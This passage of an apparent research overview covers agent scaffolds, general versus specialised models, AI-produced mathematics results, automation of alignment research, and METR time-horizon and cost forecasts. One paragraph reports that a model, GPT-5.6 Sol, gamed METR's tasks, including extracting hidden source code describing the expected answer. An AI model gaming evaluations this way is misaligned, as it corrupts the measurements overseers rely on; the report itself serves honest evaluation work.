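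They then added parts to the minimal scaffold one at a time. Proper tools for reading and editing files helped, as did assistants for particular jobs such as comparing a program's behaviour with the original. Summarising old messages or adding general-purpose assistants could make results worse. Together the parts raised scores for writing whole programs by 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

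To save money, Hu and colleagues limited each attempt at those programs to 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000, which may favour a scaffold that wastes fewer steps. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Brown predicted that scaffolds will become unnecessary, and the result still suggests that this happens one task at a time. A scaffold stops being useful for tasks that models have nearly mastered, and people then build another for harder ones.

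### Teams of agents

A team of agents divides a task among several copies of a model or several different models, which might act as planner, programmer and critic. Each has to summarise what it knows for the others, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls the resulting loss of information a "coordination tax". As single agents handle longer texts and more tools, there is less reason to divide the task. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the benefit of teams shrank as models improved. Passing tasks between a single agent and a team raised accuracy by 1.1% to 12%.

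*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) builds on an earlier study of 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. In that study, teams helped when a single agent solved fewer than about 45% of tasks and did harm above that. The new experiment used tasks in which an agent has to work with a simulated user. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 comparisons and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 points. But the results varied too much between models and tasks to show whether the loss grew with the model's ability. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that teams can do harm than that the cutoff is 45%.

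Some of the older gains from teams of agents may have come from using more computation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a comparison in which single agents matched or beat several kinds of team on multi-step reasoning questions when both could use the same number of tokens. According to the paper, teams are most defensible when their members really differ, for instance in their models or in the information they can see.

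*The Wealth of Agents* (2026) reports that adding one agent to a system made by other developers raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 53%, although the new agent alone solved only 19% of tasks. If the system simply picked the better of two finished answers, at least 13 of those 19 percentage points must have come from tasks it had failed before. A small developer could work on exactly those tasks, though a stronger general model might later solve them too.

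### Proteins, weather and robots

General models have not replaced every specialised system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. In a 2020 contest, its typical error along the chain was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. The final version took about 11 days to train on 128 processor cores. Its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, was also a network designed for molecules, although Google DeepMind already had a general model, Gemini. General models can run such programs and explain the output, so they are more a way to use AlphaFold than a replacement for it.

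Weather forecasting followed a similar course. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from 39 years of past weather and has only about 37 million parameters. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European forecasting centre began using its own learned model for daily forecasts in February 2025. Learned models overtook hand-built physics models, as Sutton would expect, but they were specialised networks, and they have since lost their leads mainly to newer specialised networks.

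Robot control is less settled. In Google's SayCan system (2022), a general language model scored how useful each of a robot's skills, such as picking up a sponge, would be for a person's request. A separately trained program estimated how likely each skill was to succeed, and the robot used the skill with the highest product of the two scores. On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, the system chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% and completed 74%. The general model took over the planning, but specialised programs still controlled the arm.

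Many specialised robot models are adapted from general ones. Google DeepMind made Gemini Robotics (2025) by training Gemini 2.0 further to produce movements. This makes absorption harder to define than for AlphaFold, because each improvement in the general model can also improve the specialised one.

### What separates the two groups

The cases differ in several ways at once.

| Case | Data | Checking an answer | Input and output | Have general models taken over? |
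|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial text | Mostly public or for sale | Cheap, with labelled examples | Text | On most public tests |
| Medical exams | Public | Cheap, with an answer key | Text | Yes |
| Doctors' own questions | Mostly published research | Expensive, needs specialists | Text | Disputed |
| Protein structure | Public | Expensive, needs experiments | Sequence to 3D positions | No |
| Weather | Public | Cheap, by waiting | Grids of numbers | No |
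| Robot control | Scarce | Cheap only in simulation | Images to movements | Partly |

Companies most often hope that private data explains why general models have not absorbed some specialised systems, but these cases give little support for that. AlphaFold and GraphCast both learned from public data, and Bloomberg's archive did not keep general models from overtaking BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT is a weak test, however, because web pages made up 82% of its financial text and Bloomberg's own writing only about 1%.

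Hospital records are a better test. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with 345 million parameters, trained on hospital notes, clearly beat much larger general models that worked from prompts. But that result is nearly four years old and, like the small financial models of 2023, these clinical models were compared with general models far weaker than today's.

Ease of checking doesn't separate the groups either. It helps developers train general models, as it did with exam questions, but weather forecasts are also easy to check and general models haven't taken them over. Disputes do seem to last longer when answers are hard to check. OpenEvidence and its rivals could have settled their argument quickly with an answer key.

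The format of the input and output is the explanation that best fits these cases. General models replaced specialised systems where both were text, but not where a system had to produce positions or grids. MedGemma's advantage on images but not on text is consistent with this. SayCan avoided the problem because its language model only had to rate commands written in words, while other programs controlled the robot's movements.

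The format of a system's output affects how much computation it needs. The weather model GraphCast describes the weather at one moment with about 236 million numbers. A language model that wrote one number per token, at 100 tokens a second, would need 27 days to describe one moment, and a ten-day forecast covers 40 of them. Understanding weather better would not make the language model write faster. It would have to write or run a separate program, and the best such program would probably look a lot like GraphCast.

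Cost also explains why people keep using small models that are no longer the best. A hospital that sorts millions of scans may prefer a model that is 500 times cheaper if it is accurate enough. Small models keep this advantage only while the price difference matters to the user, and prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast.

Demand is the hardest explanation to judge. AI companies have more reason to train their models on medicine and programming than on protein coordinates. But Google DeepMind built leading systems for proteins and weather and still kept them separate from Gemini, so demand alone doesn't lead to absorption. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of demand and format, especially since the text tasks also have the most customers.

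Repeating the hospital-notes study with a current general model would help answer the question of private data. The notes are text and hospitals want the work done, so if a small model trained on them still outperformed the general model, the result would be hard to attribute to the data's format or a lack of demand. The researchers would also have to train the general model on the same notes to find out whether the advantage comes from the specialised model or from access to the data.

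## What is left for researchers when AI does the research?

General models have absorbed only some specialised systems, but AI is also overtaking researchers. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a theorem usually needs to be proved only once. In May 2026, one mathematician found that a chatbot could produce a chapter of a doctoral thesis. About five months later, in October, OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems in a day.

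### Gowers's experiment

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson. As Gowers (2026) explains in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, papers that introduce a new concept often list more questions than their writers have time to think about, so a few are probably easy. This made these lists a good source of first problems for beginning researchers.

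Nathanson's questions are about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every number you can get by adding two members, or one member to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, with five members, and {0, 1, 3} has {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, with six. A set of k numbers has a sumset with between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 members, and every size in that range occurs. Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2^k are enough to produce every size, and asked whether smaller numbers would also be enough.

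ChatGPT took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to produce a construction whose largest number grows only in proportion to k², the best possible rate. When k is 20, 2^k is over a million and k² is 400. Nathanson's argument had in effect used powers of two, because no two pairs of them have the same sum. ChatGPT used a more compact set with the same property, of a kind mathematicians already knew.

Gowers then asked about sums of h members instead of two, which is much harder. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out which sizes are possible when k is large, but his sets contained numbers that grow exponentially with k. ChatGPT improved on this in two rounds.

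| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Reduce the bound from exponential in k to exponential in roughly √k | 16 min 41 s |
| Write this up as a paper | 47 min 39 s |
| Sketch an argument for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s |
| Check the doubtful technical points | 9 min 12 s |
| Write this up as a paper | 31 min 40 s |

The total is just under two hours, and ChatGPT spent two thirds of it on writing up.

Rajagopal judged the second result almost certainly correct. He called the first improvement a routine modification of his own work, but thought the idea behind the second was original and clever. He would have been proud to find it after a week or two. His sets used series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which nearly every number is four times another and the sums otherwise rarely coincide. ChatGPT started from much smaller numbers whose short sums never coincide, and added four times each number to the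 set. This keeps about half of the useful relations, and the numbers grow only polynomially.

Gowers contributed no mathematics, but Nathanson asked the question, and Rajagopal built the framework and asked, through Gowers, whether compact sets with the right sumset sizes existed. There is also plenty left to prove. Rajagopal derived an upper bound of k^(10h³) from ChatGPT's construction, while the true value is at least of the order of k^h. For sums of three numbers, it could be anywhere from about k³ to k^270.

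### A higher bar for a first result

A doctoral student used to have to prove a new result that somebody found interesting. Gowers concluded that the minimum is now to prove something that language models can't.

Gowers qualified this in two ways. Students can use the models too, so they only have to achieve with a model's help what the model can't achieve alone. And combinatorics, the field of the experiment, may be unusually exposed to AI because its researchers tend to start with a question and reason back from it. In other fields, people often start with a group of ideas and see where they lead, so they must judge which observations are interesting. He didn't know how good language models would be at making those judgments, and expected his comments to be out of date within months.

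### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (thezvi, 2026), the prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was open.

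The average computation per result was roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. They found prompts for only ten of the proofs, and according to press reports OpenAI published no prompts, so outsiders can't repeat most of the runs.

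A month earlier, the company had run about 10,000 copies of the model for 88 hours on one famous problem, the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Researchers can anticipate that kind of competition, because only a few problems are famous enough to justify the expense. Competition like the October run is harder to anticipate, because at a few hundred dollars per result, a company can try a problem that none of its employees has ever thought about.

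The release also weakened both of Gowers's qualifications. A student can work with the best public model, but OpenAI's was better and nobody outside the company could use it. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that the company's own advisers, a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, had warned that such models risk creating a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. The results also came from most areas of mathematics, so combinatorics was not a special case. However, the model was given problems that people had already stated precisely, so it is still unclear how well it would find a direction of its own.

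### From 372 results to a success rate

By OpenAI's count, as Leech and colleagues report it, 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. So the rate of full solution is

0.63 × 372 ≈ 234, and 234 / 4,000 ≈ 5.9%

Counting every published result as a success gives 9.3%.

Neither figure gives the chance that AI will solve another researcher's problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, notes that OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so researchers can't check whether their own problems resemble the successes or the failures. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved more. Most problems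 also got just one prompt. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of problems and the effort spent on them.

The figures don't suggest that famous problems are safer from AI, even though experts have already failed at them. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on problems from an AI-generated list of the 500 most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, that is 18%, about twice the overall rate. Part of the difference may come from publishing only significant results. Famous problems also have decades of partial results, which a model can combine.

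The rate also changes over time. The First Proof project tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, and expert mathematicians grade the answers. The best systems solved a few out of ten in February 2026, six or seven in June and nine in October, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*. The October release contained only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A full proof made with AI followed in November. Anyone who uses the 6% to estimate a project's risk should therefore treat it as a figure for one list in one month.

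Errors have so far made little difference to the count. By mid-October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results already had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

### Research programmes that lost their problems

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told CNBC that the release had destroyed the careers of early-career mathematicians and wiped out whole research programmes, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* summarises a Business Insider interview in which he said much the same, and adds that some researchers now fear they helped produce the results by using AI tools in their own work.

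Buckmaster didn't say how many programmes he meant, and he isn't neutral. He had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem and has accused OpenAI of building on his work, which the company denies. But other mathematicians describe similar losses. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove the unique games conjecture for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. The conjecture concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems, and OpenAI's release included a proof of it. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his research field and worried that it would discourage young scholars (IBTimes UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026).

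Losing a research problem to AI is worst for people early in their careers. A professor who loses one still has a job and a list of publications, while a fourth-year doctoral student may have neither.

A few days can decide who gets credit for a result. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes how a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. The mathematician Terence Tao was relieved that she had published in time. She is still the person who made the advance, and she could not have claimed that if she had spent another month improving the number.

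To protect themselves, some mathematicians no longer list open conjectures at the end of their papers, where AI companies might collect them, and others publish before they are ready, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). Bryna Kra of Northwestern University fears that people will stop sharing ideas. Each precaution makes sense for the person who takes it, but Gowers and Rajagopal both found their problems because Nathanson had published a list of questions he hadn't answered.

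### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September, 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter about the AI companies' work on famous problems. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other people had signed.

The argument is that a hard problem is useful mainly because of what people invent while failing to solve it. They develop tools, notice connections with other subjects and ask new questions. A proof that arrives without this work settles only one statement. Tao told a similar story about Navier–Stokes in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), in which the problem is solved but the lessons, collaborations and new targets that the search would have produced are lost. After the October release, he observed that the results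 were leading to far fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than traditional breakthroughs do.

That may partly be a matter of time and of quality. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. Martin Hairer, who advises OpenAI and also signed the letter, says that a problem's importance depends on the new avenues it opens, which takes years to judge. Leech and colleagues point to one early sign of such avenues, an outside paper that already builds on the partial Riemann result.

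Explaining AI-written proofs is therefore one kind of work that grows as AI proves more, though it's less clear that people will do it for long. ChatGPT took 2 minutes and 23 seconds to turn the rambling argument it first gave Gowers into something like an ordinary mathematical paper, and a later model may write the clear 20-page account that the October papers lack. If the aim is for mathematicians to understand the subject, they would still have to read that account and understand it themselves.

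Some researchers want to refuse the results altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the claim that the release advances the subject. Refusing the results may preserve a way of working that its members value, but it doesn't restore anyone's priority, because the proofs are public.

### Which research tasks AI takes over first

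Mathematics is an extreme case because a computer can check the answers. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes some tasks like that and many that are very different.

David Africa, writing for a team that does such research and also funds it, tried to sort them. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, lists five properties that determine how soon AI takes over a research task:

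- how cheaply somebody can check the output
- how well specified the task is
- how quickly each attempt gets feedback
- how much training data exists for that type of work
- how many fields of knowledge the task combines (fewer is easier)

These tend to go together, so Africa groups research into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Running a standard set of tests on a new model; proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
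| B. Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy; finding a new proof strategy | AI can take over open-ended machine-learning experiments by mid-2027 |
| C. Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain from AI's help, but no sudden change within 18 months |
| D. Strategic judgement | Choosing what a field should work on; judging whether a safety plan would succeed | Last to be automated |

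Africa thinks alignment research is mostly short of category C. Three of his team's five research agendas explicitly lacked the right precise questions. A model can suggest twenty definitions of deception, but somebody has to recognise the one that captures what people are worried about. He expects that skill to become more valuable as AI makes experiments cheaper, and he advises funders to stop funding people who mainly carry out other people's plans.

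He has a stake in this conclusion, since he describes category D as his own team's core function. He also admits he had hardly any quantitative evidence on category C.

### How the forecasts have done

Nine months later, AI has moved through the first two categories faster than Africa expected. He thought well-specified mathematical and theoretical work might lag behind machine-learning experiments by 6 to 12 months, and that people would remain essential longer in theoretical computer science. Within seven months, OpenAI's model proved the unique games conjecture, a central problem in that field. Finding a new proof strategy is category B work, but a proof is precisely specified and easy to check, so his five properties predicted this result better than his categories did.

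His dates may also have been late because of a slip with units. He extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. He started from 14.5 hours in March, which he thought might be too high, and assumed a doubling every 129 days. By the beginning of October, 201 days later, that gives

14.5 × 2^(201/129) ≈ 43 hours

Africa called this about two days, which is right for 24-hour days but amounts to more than five eight-hour working days. His trend therefore implied week-long tasks by October 2026, though he expected them by mid-2027.

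In alignment research, the best evidence for early automation is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026). AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The work was open-ended, but each failure came with a score, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. People had already done the category C work of deciding what to measure. The experiment does not show whether the methods would work as well on much larger models.

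AI still seems to be worse than people at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance but clearly worse than the human estimate.

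In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The sample is too small to show that models are getting worse at this, but it shows no sign of the steep improvement seen in mathematics over the same months. Africa's forecast for judgement has held so far, with half of his 18 months remaining.

### Will AI take over judgement as well?

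Mathematicians were already divided on this in the summer. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is based on interviews with 20 of them at a congress in July. Many expected AI to keep complementing their work, at least in the near future. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, expected it to become "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematicians' work very soon. The October release fits his view better, at least for solving problems. In September, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford had still not seen AI make the creative leaps that produce new mathematics, though he thought AI companies might target that next.

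Judgement may lose value partly because many quick trials can replace it. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas for fixing a fault in a model, and 50 of them work. A researcher who tests ten at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works. An expert whose guesses are right one time in five will find two on average with the same ten tests. If agents can test all 1,000, they find all 50, and the expert's skill at guessing makes no difference. OpenAI did something similar when it gave its model 4,000 problems instead of asking mathematicians which ones looked close to being solved. Africa reports the same tendency in machine learning, where many quick experiments partly replace intuition.

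Testing many ideas only works if a trial shows whether the idea succeeded. No quick experiment can establish that a plan for controlling a far more capable future system will work, or that a definition of deception covers everything important. Someone also has to decide which faults are worth a thousand trials. So as experiments become easier to run, guessing what will work matters less and knowing what would count as success matters more.

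A second argument is that models may get better at judging, as they did at proving. Africa suggests that good taste in research might just be reasoning and search that people experience as intuition. If so, a general improvement in reasoning could suddenly give models good taste. He also thinks that new ways to check claims about alignment could turn category C work into category B. One person he consulted thought that humans might no longer have better opinions than AI by the end of 2026, which looks too early given the TASTE results.

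Near-chance scores on TASTE are weak evidence against a sudden improvement. GPT-3 also scored at chance on the Word in Context test, and a larger model passed it two years later. But Word in Context had an answer key. If experts agree with each other's choices only about 77% of the time, a model trained on those choices gets a much noisier signal and could learn to copy the experts' shared mistakes. Data on whether the chosen projects turned out well would be a better signal, but would take years to collect.

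Some of the optimists Africa spoke to thought most strategic judgement would turn out to be unnecessary, because people could establish a system's safety from several independent lines of evidence, none of which requires unusual wisdom to assess. If they are right, alignment becomes a large amount of category B and C work, and AI will do much of it. Otherwise, somebody has to weigh arguments that nobody can check, and it would make little sense to give that job to the systems whose safety is in question.

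### Learning judgement without the easy problems

Whichever view is right, the people who now have good judgement acquired it by doing the work that AI is taking over. Africa's advice to fund judgement and stop funding execution may be sensible for the next two years, but it would leave newcomers few ways to learn. Mathematics will have the same problem if supervisors run out of easy first problems for students. Daniel Litt, a professor of mathematics, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a chance human expertise in the subject will be "totally lost".

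Gowers no longer recommends struggling with hard problems to anyone who wants their name on a theorem, but he still sees value in it. Solving hard problems teaches people how problem-solving works in a way that reading solutions doesn't. He expects people who have done it to be much better at solving problems with AI, just as good programmers are better at directing coding tools. Like the other arguments that expertise multiplies what AI produces, this one may fail once AI needs no direction.

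For training, however, it doesn't matter much whether AI has already solved the problem. A student can learn from proving a theorem that a model proved last year, as long as the student doesn't look at the model's proof. Universities would then have to reward something other than new results. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao and others want more human-centred training and stronger oral defences. An examiner who questions a student for two hours can find out what the student understands, even if a model wrote every proof in the thesis.

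## Estimating whether a project will be overtaken before it is finished

A student who wants a new result, and not only the training, still has to guess whether AI will produce it first. Researchers have measured how quickly AI takes on longer tasks and how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. These rates help with the guess, but they don't show when AI will overtake a particular project, so the student also has to test the project itself.

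### How METR measures time horizons

A trend in scores on one benchmark is a poor guide to the future, because models soon reach its maximum score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast scores on the tests that will challenge later models, since those tests don't exist yet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

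METR hires professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Such a curve can have the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

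Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which makes b about 0.8. The model would still succeed about 36% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, so the horizon is not a hard limit. The 80% horizon is more relevant to work that must be reliable, and it was roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon for the six recent models Metavert lists.

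A horizon also does little to predict whether a model will succeed at any single task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated how fast the 50% horizon had been doubling.

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
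| 2019 onwards | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days |

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November with still longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold per year.

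If the horizon is now H, doubles every D months, and the core of a project would take an expert L hours, the horizon reaches the project after

months = D × log₂(L / H)

If a project takes 400 hours and AI's time horizon is 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach a 50% chance of completing the project in 12 months. Reaching 80% would take another 7 to 12 months.

The hours have to belong to one task that can't easily be split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks. A project to label 10,000 documents is therefore short on this scale, even if it would take a person two years. In the 2026 post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee doubts that the concept still works for tasks of several working weeks, so the 12 months are a rough guide at best.

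### Noise, cheating and tidy tasks

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. A March note from METR (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake then lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would take more than a year to grow from 5 hours to 66.

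Cheating made METR's (2026) estimate of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost meaningless. In tests in June, the model exploited faults in the tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

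In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's tasks and to its small sample of human testers, which he considers biased. A computer can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires working with other people or agents. METR acknowledges these differences from ordinary work, and data from AI companies suggest that they matter a great deal.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours without help. That implies the agents succeed half the time on tasks of about three hours or a little less, whereas on METR's tests agents succeed half the time on tasks that take a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes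 at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. His evidence is for an 80% success rate, and horizons have grown faster at lower rates. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months.

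If the horizon is three hours instead of 40, the formula gives 25 months for the 400-hour project instead of 12. The 12-month estimate suits a project with a precise statement and an automatic check, and the 25-month estimate suits work in which people have to keep deciding what to do next. METR's November update includes some work of this second kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

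### The falling price of a given score

A project can also lose its justification when AI produces the same result far more cheaply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of five benchmarks over time. They found that the price of a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. Answering GPQA's science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question with o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

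The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold per year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold per year for games. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year after two years.

These rates are useful for a project whose main advantage is cost. If general models became 13 times cheaper every year, they would close a 500-fold cost gap like MedGemma's in about two years and five months. If they became 4.7 times cheaper every year, closing the gap would take about four years.

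How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold per year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that developers may tune models to well-known benchmarks. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that finished work includes retries, checking and human sign-off, so its price probably falls much more slowly.

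The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure the price of research directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper than people only below that budget. METR used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible, and where a 1% improvement by people cost very roughly $2,500. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

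So in this contest, AI was more cost-effective only for small improvements. The strongest of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, already have successors. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that time horizons doubled about every three months even under strict cost limits.

### How past forecasts turned out

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on 30 June 2022. If someone had relied on this forecast to start a four-year project to reach 50%, Minerva would have overtaken it in less than a year.

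The same forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, the broad exam, but overestimated progress on a test of whether tiny malicious changes to an image fool a model. Later forecasts have also been too low in some cases and too high in others.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score in June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
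| Length of software tasks AI can do in late 2026, in the fast scenario of *AI 2027* | 2025 | Months | About a working week |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) | Early 2026 | Over 100 hours | About a working week in November |
| How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026 (Greenblatt) | Not given | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic |

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Naam reports the *AI 2027* forecast, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports Ryan Greenblatt's in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate for Anthropic has an interval of about 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt's forecast may have been only slightly too low. The 100-hour guess is also hard to score, because its author doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test it.

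In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold per year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure is again tenfold per year, so the slowdown has not started yet, though the forecast could still prove correct.

People remember forecasts that failed badly, so this collection exaggerates how bad forecasters are. Still, forecasters tended to underestimate AI's progress on exams with definite answers and overestimate it on long tasks. A researcher whose project resembles an exam question should therefore plan for AI to be able to do it well before the median forecast.

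### From a rate to a risk

Suppose each new model has a chance p of overtaking a project, and n models appear before the project ends. The project survives one model with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it is overtaken is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

We can use 6% for p, the share of problems that OpenAI's model fully solved in the October release. Over eight changes of leading model (n = 8), which take about 13 months at one every seven weeks, the risk is 1 − 0.94^8, or 39%. Minor releases should not count towards n, because a cheaper version of an existing model rarely solves anything new.

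The formula uses the same probability p of overtaking the project for every model, which is wrong for two reasons. Models improve, so p should rise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But the problems that remain unsolved are harder than average, which lowers p.

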